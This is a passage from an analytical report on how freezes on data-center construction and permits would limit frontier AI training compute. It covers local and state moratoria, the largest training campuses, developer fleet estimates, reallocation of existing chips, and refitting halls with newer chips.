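The remaining projects were unaffected because the moratorium didn't cover their site, permit or timeline. Many places adopted a freeze when nobody had proposed to build there. In Indiana, Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White counties had no data centers when they enacted theirs, and SemiAnalysis knew of nothing there beyond early plans. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, gives more examples. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, froze construction through 2031 to protect its water supply, also without a specific proposal. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a site in Hermantown, which is across the state line in Minnesota and outside Superior's control.

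Elsewhere, projects already had legal protection or did not need the frozen approval until after the moratorium was due to end. For example, a six-month pause on zoning decisions does not delay a developer who will spend the next year waiting for a transformer.

The most dramatic state proposal, an 18-month pause in Maine, would have stopped very little because the state had less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity. The legislature approved the pause in April, but the governor vetoed it.

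Data Center Watch reports much more disruption. Press coverage of its data in September put the value of disrupted projects at $68 billion. Both sets of figures can be right, because Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, with or without a moratorium. SemiAnalysis counts the gigawatts in its own forecast that a moratorium will delay, and that forecast already excluded most speculative projects.

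If a developer drops a project in one county because of local opposition and applies in another, the first county has blocked a project possibly worth billions of dollars, but the forecast for national data-center capacity hasn't changed. Knuhtsen and colleagues say developers often move projects this way, and increasingly withdraw before a formal vote so that other counties can't point to a public rejection. The total dollar value of blocked projects is also hard to convert into gigawatts, since some announced values include the chips and others cover only the building.

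The SemiAnalysis measure is the more relevant of the two for training compute, but its audit provides little evidence about a national freeze. Local moratoria fail largely because developers can move to another county, and a federal law would set the same rule in every county. The findings about permits and timing are more applicable, because a national permit freeze of a year or so would also have no effect on any project that already held its permits or didn't need them yet.

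### Statewide freezes and on-site power

The audit left out Texas, where the state government has done more than any county. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections and ordered an audit of the queue for them. On September 21, the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits for data centers, so developers who had planned to avoid the grid by building their own gas plants couldn't get permits for those plants.

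Barkin and colleagues call a prolonged freeze the biggest single risk to their forecast. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the US capacity they expect in 2028, or more than 18 gigawatts. The grid operator aims to file its audit report on December 10, but that would not by itself restart permitting. If permits resumed soon afterward, the freeze would have lasted about three months, which some projects could absorb. If the state waited for its legislature to finish its regular session at the end of May 2027, the freeze would last about eight months. It could approach a year if permitting depended on new rules taking effect in late summer.

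Oregon first barred data centers from state land, then on October 9 extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls this a de facto moratorium. In Virginia, a state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium the same month.

Environmental permit requirements can stop a project that a building moratorium would not cover. Project Jupiter, a planned OpenAI campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing with STACK Infrastructure, depended on two on-site gas plants. The developers asked for nitrogen-oxide limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year, just under the 250-ton threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments and an order for a hearing, Oracle withdrew the turbine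 applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route.

Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029. Ordinary permits seem to have delayed the campus by about two years, even without a moratorium. A permit freeze that covered on-site power could therefore limit computing capacity more than one that covered only buildings. It would also delay projects already well into construction if they had started building before securing their power.

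### The largest training campuses

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus 1 opened in Memphis, according to Epoch AI. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months. Over a year, that means about 3.3 times the computing power from 2.3 times the electricity. The ratio of the two, about 1.4, closely matches the 40% yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

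Frontier developers already depend on sites of this size. Ontiveros and colleagues say that models such as GPT-6 were produced at the campuses in Abilene, Texas, and in Indiana and Georgia. The table gives Epoch AI's observations up to early June 2026 and its projections from that time.

| Campus | Owner (main user) | Observed H100e | Projected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 1.0 million, October 2026 |
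| New Carlisle | Amazon (Anthropic) | 690,000 | 1.7 million, March 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 560,000 | 1.1 million, July 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (OpenAI) | 510,000 | 1.0 million, November 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft (OpenAI, Microsoft) | 450,000 | 890,000, February 2027 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft (OpenAI, Microsoft) | 370,000 | 740,000, June 2026 |
| Abilene expansion | Microsoft | 0 | 1.5 million, November 2027 |
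| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 0 | 2.0 million, October 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not listed | 0 | 3.5 million, November 2027 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 0 | 3.7 million, January 2028 |

Some of the later figures have already changed. For example, Colossus 2 has exceeded its July projection and now has about 1.5 million H100e. The campuses in the bottom four rows matter most for a freeze. They had no working AI chips when Epoch last observed them, but together they should reach 10.7 million H100e by January 2028, more than three times what the other six had combined.

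Under a freeze on new starts, Meta could finish Hyperion, and the computing power of the largest single site would rise to about two and a half times its present level. Under a strict freeze such as the federal bill, which has no grandfathering clause, Hyperion would remain unfinished and the largest site would stay close to 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. Either Hyperion or the Cedar Rapids campus could handle that run alone, but no site operating today could.

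This assumes that a whole campus counts as one project. Builders put up a large campus one hall at a time over several years, and a stricter rule could exempt only the halls with foundations on the day the law took effect. Meta might then be able to finish only part of Hyperion. New York's bill refers to "projects that commenced construction", which seems to favor the developer, at least if the halls share a single plan.

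A freeze on new construction starts would have little effect on the largest single site before 2028. Sites take nearly two years to build, so one not started by December 2026 would probably not open until well into 2028 even without a freeze.

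## How much existing computing power could be moved to training

Even a strict freeze would leave developers with every chip that is already running. They use a small part of this computing power to train the models they release. The rest runs experiments, serves customers or belongs to other companies. A developer that couldn't open new data centers would look first at how much of the rest it could move to training.

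### From the world's chips to a single training run

"AI compute" can mean all the AI chips in the world, the chips that frontier developers use, the share of those chips used for research, or the share used for final training runs. The largest of these quantities is more than a hundred times the smallest.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Decoder's figure of 15 million came from an earlier Epoch count. Not all of these chips were running, because a chip can spend weeks or months in a server factory or a half-equipped hall before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI therefore estimates the capacity in operation from the sales total one or two quarters earlier, which gives 16 million or 12 million H100e. The sales total includes retired chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains,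 but recent sales are so large that old chips hardly affect it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100e.

Most of this hardware is in the United States, where the freeze would apply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the same share applies to chips in operation, roughly 9 to 12 million H100e were running in the United States at the end of 2025. In an earlier count of known chip clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI also found about three-quarters of the world total in the United States.

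Five American developers probably had more compute than anyone else. The figures below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), show the compute each developer used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of electrical power |
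| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about the Colossus sites |

The five fleets total 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's operating chips if 16 million were running and 51% if 12 million were. Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably had less than half.

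### How solid the fleet estimates are

Epoch AI gets each range by repeating the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reporting the middle 90% of the results (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). It has much better inputs for some companies than for others.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close enough to make the first estimate fairly trustworthy.

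The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it rests on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look small. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but its reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Perhaps much of the capacity arrived late in the year, or Amazon's and Google's chips cost Anthropic less than Nvidia's cost OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus alone had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which provides a lower bound.

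For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the 5 million H100e that Google owned, assumes that 69% of them were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. The share that goes to Meta's lab is also uncertain, because Meta uses a large part of its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI calls its estimate of that share "pretty rough". SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published chip counts for its sites.

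All five fleets have grown a lot in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, about triple its 2025 spending. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of December, which Epoch AI interprets as another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing power. Threefold to fourfold growth would give OpenAI 5 to 7 million H100e and Anthropic 3.6 to 4.8 million.

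The world's stock has grown almost as fast. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the start of the year. If total sales have kept to their recent pace, chip makers will have sold about 50 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026. But detailed evidence on how companies divide their compute exists only for 2024 and 2025, so the end of 2025 is the better base for calculation.

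### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, with around 900,000 H100 equivalents going to research. The year before, research accounted for about $5 billion of a reported $6.8 billion cloud bill, or nearly three-quarters.

Other developers also spend most of their compute budgets on research. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, or 60% of its total, and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Research made up 79% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year.

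Final training runs account for a small share of research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research spending from the stock-market documents. They estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, converted that to chip-hours, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's high figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, its share falls to 12.2%, but this understates the true share because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ a lot in size and business, and each spent less than a quarter of its research budget on the runs that produced its products.

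| Quantity at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| AI chips in operation worldwide | 12–16 million |
| Five frontier developers | 6.1 million |
| OpenAI's fleet | 1.74 million |
| OpenAI's research compute | about 0.9 million |
| OpenAI's final training runs, at the 2024 share | about 0.09 million |

The last row is an average over time. OpenAI could use the same amount of compute in three months by running about 350,000 H100e, and do no final training for the rest of the year.

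These are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of FLOP because a dollar doesn't always buy the same number of operations. A company pays for its chips by the hour, even when they sit idle while a failed experiment restarts or a researcher looks for a bug. Engineers plan a final run carefully to keep the hardware busy. Suppose a developer spends $10 of every $100 on final runs at 30% utilization and $90 on experiments at 15%. The final runs then perform 18% of the operations for 10% of the money. In this invented example, moving a chip from experiments to a final run also doubles the arithmetic it does.

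The advantage of a final run over experiments shrinks as developers put more reinforcement learning into it, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. It consists largely of the model producing answers, which is the less efficient step. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and the technical appendix has a lower range of 1–10%.

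### The largest run on a fixed fleet

Imagine that a developer devotes one million H100e to a single run for 100 days at 35% utilization. Each H100e performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3×10^27 FLOP

A training run of that size would use six times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest run in its database. OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 would almost have been enough for such a run. This result depends on several assumptions and on the size of developers' current training runs.

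| Version of the example | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million H100e, 35% utilization, 100 days | 3.0×10^27 | 6 | 30 |
| Utilization of 15% | 1.3×10^27 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization | 6.0×10^27 | 12 | 60 |
| Nine months instead of 100 days | 8.2×10^27 | 16 | 82 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 | 5.3×10^27 | 11 | 53 |
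| Half of a fleet of 5 million H100e | 7.6×10^27 | 15 | 76 |

The table includes an 8-bit row because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 performs almost 2×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed because its researchers believe major laboratories now also train in that format. The last row shows roughly what OpenAI could do today if its fleet has reached the low end of the forecasts.

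The column for a 10^26 FLOP run matters because Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train. If current runs are closer to 10^26 FLOP than to Grok 4's total, existing chips leave five times as much room for growth. At the usual fivefold growth a year, room for a sixfold increase would last about 13 months, and room for a thirtyfold increase would last a little over two years.

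If public estimates are right and the trend has continued since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest training runs passed 3×10^27 FLOP around August 2026 and are now near 5×10^27. Half of a fleet of 5 million would then sustain the trend for only about three more months. Nobody outside the companies can say which scenario is closer to the truth, because the companies publish so little about their recent models.

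Smaller runs would also change the effect of a freeze. A company that has more than a million H100e but trains its best models with 10^26 FLOP has chosen not to do a much larger run, so a shortage of chips for final training is not holding it back. A freeze would then hurt the company mainly by limiting the number of experiments it can run.

Colossus 2 could handle the million-chip example alone. The bigger versions would need several sites working together, which would create networking problems.

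### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI had been using for its own models, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity ramped up. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

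So Anthropic gained computing power equivalent to almost a quarter of its end-2025 fleet, plus the Colossus 2 share, within weeks and without new construction. It later bought more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its agreements with SpaceX between May and October total as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.

The first agreement cost $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025. Its price per chip is hard to calculate without knowing how much of Colossus 2 it included, but a similar deal with Google can be estimated. From October 2026, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is around $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year contracts in August 2025.

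The Colossus 1 rental is an uncertain guide to what would happen under a freeze, for two reasons. First, it moved chips from one frontier developer to another, so it did not increase the industry's total compute for frontier AI. Second, SpaceX could spare the chips because it was filling a new site, Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held about half of the computing power at SpaceX's two sites. By the middle of 2026, Colossus 2 had grown so much that SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100e after the rental, and it was training Grok 5 at the new site. If a strict freeze had stopped work on Colossus 2, SpaceX would have had to give up half of its computing power to make the same deal, and it might well have refused.

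If a freeze made chips scarce, SpaceX could use the cancellation clause to give three months' notice, then ask for a higher price or take the chips back for its own models.

### What each kind of reallocation costs

A developer can make a single training run larger by outbidding other cloud customers for chips, cutting its own experiments, cutting service to its users or letting the run continue for longer. Only outbidding and cutting service increase the developer's total research compute, and outbidding increases the industry's total only when the chips come from outside frontier AI.

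A developer could outbid other customers for existing computing power. Renting one million H100e for 100 days would cost $3 to $4 billion at 2025 prices and about $11 billion at the price Google is paying SpaceX. Anthropic could afford either. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

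AI developers trying to buy existing computing power for training would have more trouble finding a seller than finding the money. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of it already has a profitable use. Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud division, where other companies hold contracts that can last five years or more. Smaller AI companies, businesses that run open-weight models, and users in fields such as biology and video generation would probably lose access first, as their contracts ran out. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its compute and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

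The number of existing chips also sets a hard limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If no chips were added anywhere and the two companies' use kept growing fourfold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world after 14 to 16 months.

**Cutting experiments** frees the most compute and costs no extra money, since the developer has already paid for the chips. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a company that stopped all other research could use ten times as much compute for final runs. It couldn't stop everything, because a final run needs synthetic data and a tested recipe. A pause of a few months is more realistic than a year, because experiments are also how developers find better algorithms, and a company that skipped them for a year would have a very large model built with old methods.

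A developer that copies others can run fewer experiments. This may explain why MiniMax spent a higher share on final runs, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, spent about the same share on final runs as OpenAI, so Denain and Wu treat the idea as unproven. Companies at the frontier can't reduce their experiments this way because they have nobody ahead of them to copy.

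**Cutting service** is the most expensive way to get compute, at least for Anthropic. Forlini reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. If inference still took 40% of compute, as in 2025, and revenue fell in proportion to the service withdrawn, moving a tenth of the fleet from inference to research would use up 25% of Anthropic's serving capacity and lose it about $2.9 billion in quarterly revenue. Renting the same compute at the average price it was paying would have cost $560 million, about a fifth as much. If inference now takes 60% of compute, the lost revenue would be about three and a half times the rental cost.

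This explains why Anthropic rents chips at prices that would have seemed absurdly high a year earlier. It also roughly indicates how far prices could rise under a freeze, since developers would keep bidding until renting another chip cost as much as taking one away from customers.

A company that moved computing power from serving customers to training might lose a larger share of its revenue than the share of computing power it moved. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for the computing power it has ordered, while its customers can leave whenever they like. If a company slowed its service for three months to train a model, it might not win back the customers who left. It could limit the loss by first slowing service for the users who pay least.

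Extending a training run from 100 days to nine months multiplies the FLOP by 2.7 on the same chips. However, the model comes out almost six months later, with a design its engineers fixed at the start, and a competitor with a shorter run can release a newer model in the meantime. This disadvantage would perhaps be smaller under a construction freeze, because competitors would also be short of chips.

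Some chips would be hard to move to training at any price. About a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on services that cloud companies host, and Anthropic may not be able to reassign it. Chips from different makers also need different software. Anthropic has spent years building a system that distributes its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. A developer without such a system would find it harder to switch suddenly from serving to training.

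### Would paying users get the chips first?

All of this assumes that developers would move compute toward training, but they might do the opposite. Demand for AI is growing very fast, and if the supply of chips stopped growing, developers might use a growing share of their chips to serve paying customers. A freeze would then cut the computing power used for training by more than it cut total computing power.

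Prices and revenue support this argument. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% so far that year, which suggests that demand was already outrunning supply. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell from nearly three-quarters in 2024 to half in 2025.

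OpenAI's research compute grew from about 280,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 900,000 a year later, even though its share of the fleet fell from three-quarters to half as more of it went to serving users. The fleet more than quadrupled over that year, so computing power for both research and users increased.

A freeze would remove this option. If the fleet can't grow, any increase in the share for users reduces the computing power left for research. If OpenAI's research share fell from a half to a third with no new chips, its research compute would shrink by a third. The 2025 record is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it depended on new data centers.

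Still, developers have strong reasons to keep chips for research. They can raise prices when chips are scarce, which lets them serve fewer requests without losing revenue. They also lose business when their models fall behind. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. Anthropic also told investors, Mowshowitz notes, that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and a company that believes this won't use all of its chips to serve customers.

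Anthropic's spending gives no sign that serving customers was taking computing power away from research. Its compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, an increase of more than 70%, while revenue rose 45%. If the company had used all the extra compute to serve customers, revenue should have grown about as fast as the bill. This is weak evidence, because the third-quarter figure includes some infrastructure and the SpaceX chips were unusually expensive.

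Growing demand would probably gradually reduce total research compute over a freeze of several years, but it is much less of an obstacle to one very large run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have done the run in the worked example with little more than its research chips, and its customers would hardly have noticed during those 100 days.

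## Newer chips in existing halls

Unlike moving chips from one use to another, replacing old chips with faster ones in an existing hall can raise total computing power without a new building. The federal bill would probably forbid this as an upgrade, but a freeze on new construction starts or permits might allow it. The gain would then depend on how much more computing the new chips deliver with the same electricity.

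### Why power sets the limit

A hall's grid connection, transformers and cooling plant each have a maximum load and are slow to enlarge. Floor space is usually plentiful. A 250-megawatt example in NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* has 1,536 racks of AI chips in a 972,500-square-foot building, or about 630 square feet per rack. Each rack stands on less than ten square feet, and aisles, pumps, electrical rooms and network equipment take up much of the rest.

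Chips use less than half of a site's power. Epoch AI estimates that for every watt a chip draws, its server draws 1.53 watts in total. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4 at peak load. Together these factors come to 2.44, so a 1,000-watt chip needs about 2.4 kilowatts of the site's supply. An operator who installed twice as many of the same racks would have to leave about half of them switched off. With power fixed, new chips add computing power only to the extent that they perform more operations per joule, apart from any power the operator can save on cooling and other overhead.

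### Chip specifications, at one precision

A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. The table gives speeds at 8-bit precision, which is the basis for H100-equivalents, and at 16-bit precision for comparison. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second.

| Nvidia system | 8-bit petaFLOPS per chip | 16-bit petaFLOPS per chip | Power per chip | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
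| H100, four servers to a rack | 2.0 | 1.0 | 700 W | about 40 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1,200 W | about 132 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1,400 W | 142 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 17.5 | 4.0 | about 2,100 W | 227 kW |

An H100 rack holds 32 chips, while GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks each hold 72. The GB200 rack figure is 72 chips times 1,200 watts, multiplied by Epoch AI's factor of 1.53. It falls within the 120–140 kilowatts that TechSpot gives for GB200 and GB300 racks. Converge Digest reports the GB300 figure for a hydrogen-powered site that the cloud company Lambda occupies. Nvidia's planning figure for a Vera Rubin rack is 227 kilowatts at the chips' highest power setting. The power per Rubin chip is estimated by dividing the rack's power by 72 and then by 1.53.

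The newer GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8 or 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* explains that the chip's improvements are in 4-bit speed and memory, and that it draws 200 watts more. A developer training at 8 bits in a hall with fixed power would therefore get slightly less computing from GB300s than from GB200s.

Advertised speeds can mislead in either direction. Nvidia's headline speed for a Rubin chip, 50 petaFLOPS, is about 50 times the H100's 16-bit speed, but it is a 4-bit figure for inference and assumes "sparsity", meaning the chip can skip some of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. Training rarely meets that condition. Without sparsity, a Rubin chip is about nine times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits and four times as fast at 16 bits.

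It is just as easy to underestimate the gain from newer chips. At 8 bits and without sparsity, a Vera Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 rack, which matches the comparison by SemiAnalysis. Nvidia lists 1,260 petaFLOPS for the Rubin rack and 720 for the GB200 rack, so the improvement looks like 75%, but only the GB200 figure includes sparsity.

Google's performance claims need the same care. *Our eighth generation TPUs* advertises that the new training chip, TPU 8t, has nearly three times the computing performance per pod (a tightly linked group of chips) of the previous generation, Ironwood. A pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips reaches 121 exaFLOPS at 4 bits, while Google rated an Ironwood pod at 42.5 exaFLOPS at 8 bits. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the advertised "nearly 3x", but that comparison is fair only for work that can use 4-bit numbers, and ServeTheHome notes that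 some functions can't.

*Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (heise online) reports that a single TPU 8t reaches 12.6 petaFLOPS at 4 bits. It also reports that a pod of 1,152 TPU 8i chips, the version for inference, reaches 11.6 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, or about 10 petaFLOPS per chip. That is also about the chip's 4-bit speed, so one of the precision labels may be wrong.

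Performance per watt is the most useful measure for a hall with fixed power. ServeTheHome puts the TPU 8t's performance per watt at around twice Ironwood's. Google could therefore roughly double the computing power of an Ironwood hall by refilling it with TPU 8t chips, if its training software makes good use of the newer chip's lower precision.

### Refilling a 100-megawatt hall

Suppose an operator has a hall full of H100s that can draw 100 megawatts in total. Dividing by 1.4 for cooling and losses and by 1.14 for networking leaves about 62.7 megawatts for the servers. H100 racks at 40 kilowatts each would use that up after about 1,570 racks, or 50,000 chips. Doing the same sum for each later system gives the following:

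| Hall filled with | Racks | Chips | H100e | Gain at 8 bits | Gain at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,570 | 50,000 | 50,000 | – | – |
| GB200 NVL72 | 475 | 34,000 | 86,000 | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| GB300 NVL72 | 440 | 32,000 | 80,000 | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 276 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 3.5× | 1.6× |

The refilled hall would hold fewer than a fifth as many racks as before, leaving most of the floor empty. The overhead multipliers affect the number of chips but don't affect the gain, provided they stay the same after the refit. Liquid cooling usually wastes less power than air cooling, so the real gain could be a little larger.

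The last column shows that at 16 bits, a Rubin hall at full power does no better than a GB200 hall. Nearly all of Rubin's advantage for training depends on using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A laboratory that still did much of its training at 16 bits would gain far less than 3.5-fold.

Vendors' figures are higher. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a 5-megawatt design with 1,152 Rubin chips. At that density, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 chips, for a gain of about 4.1 times. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site lists 40,000 chips and 700 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, which would be a gain of about seven times.

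Nvidia's figure of 700 exaFLOPS from 40,000 chips is hard to accept for training. The chips would fill about 556 racks, which would draw 126 megawatts before cooling, at 227 kilowatts each. The design caps each chip's power and moves unused power between racks, on the assumption that they won't all peak together, but in a large training run thousands of chips do the same work in step. According to Nvidia's documentation, training leaves less headroom than inference, yet the 700 exaFLOPS is the full speed of one chip multiplied by 40,000. A gain of 3.5 to 4 times is a safer estimate for training.

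Existing data centers probably still have some unused power. Nvidia's Boyle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a data center provisioned for a gigawatt probably uses only about 600 megawatts on average, because operators reserve power for peaks that seldom occur. Nvidia's power-management software also works with Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. An operator could therefore use it to add racks at some existing sites without replacing anything, if those sites have enough cooling, networking and space.

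### How a refit works

The work starts with a survey of the incoming power, the cooling plant and the structure. Standard designs for AI halls aren't much help. Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric, which sells electrical and cooling equipment, said in Data Center Frontier's *Modernizing Legacy Data Centers for the AI Revolution* that reference designs "assume that you have the footprint", and that nobody draws up a separate one for each old building.

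Engineers then install liquid cooling, usually as two loops. Pumps send water from outdoor coolers or chillers to coolant distribution units near the hall. Inside these units, the water takes heat from a separate loop of cleaner fluid that flows through metal plates on the chips. For sites without a suitable water supply, Schneider Electric's *Brownfield data center modernization for AI* (2026) describes units that pass the heat from the liquid into the room's air. These units don't need water pipes run to the racks, but the old air-conditioning still has to remove the heat.

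Electricians replace cables, breakers and the equipment that feeds each rack, often moving to a higher voltage, such as 415 volts, to deliver the same power with less current. Structural engineers check whether the floor can carry the new racks. Finally, technicians convert a few racks as a trial, then work through the hall row by row so the other rows can keep running. Installing a rack is quick once everything else is ready, and at the Lambda site, installing GB300 systems took under two hours.

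Published costs and durations for retrofits vary widely, and most come from companies that sell them. *Retrofitting Legacy Data Centers for AI*, from Introl, a contractor that installs AI hardware, gives several of these figures, including some for a 2008 hall that took 800 H100s after a refit. Introl's *Liquid Cooling vs Air* cites a project from a California Energy Commission study, and its *Complete Guide to NVIDIA B200 vs GB200 Deployment* estimates the cost of preparing air-cooled halls for GB200 racks. Nautilus Data Technologies' *What H100 Deployments Are Teaching Us About the Blackwell Era* covers sites that already have liquid cooling but need more of it.

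| Work | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting a 2008 hall for 800 H100s | $4.2 million | 4 months |
| Liquid cooling for 1,200 servers in 17 racks | $470,557 | Not given |
| Preparing power and cooling for a 10-rack installation | $0.5–1.5 million | 3 months |
| Preparing an air-cooled hall for GB200 racks | $5–10 million per megawatt | Not given |
| Raising a liquid-cooled H100 site to Blackwell density | Not given | 6–12 months |

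The 800 H100s would draw about a megawatt, so that project cost roughly $4 million per megawatt, slightly below Introl's range for the much denser GB200. At $5–10 million per megawatt, refitting the 100-megawatt hall would cost $500 million to $1 billion, plus the cost of the new chips. This estimate is rough, because none of the completed projects in the table is close to that size.

Introl expects no downtime during the first three months if the contractor plans the work properly. But in AI Magazine (2025), an executive at LiquidStack, a cooling company, called refitting air-cooled halls "very disruptive" because they have no provision for the pipes. Even a slow refit tends to be faster than constructing a new building.

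A gain this large would soon make up for downtime. If the H100 hall shut completely for six months and reopened with Rubin chips, it would make up the lost computation within about ten weeks of reopening. The shutdown would still be a serious problem for a developer in the middle of a training run or with customers to serve.

### Halls that cannot take the new racks

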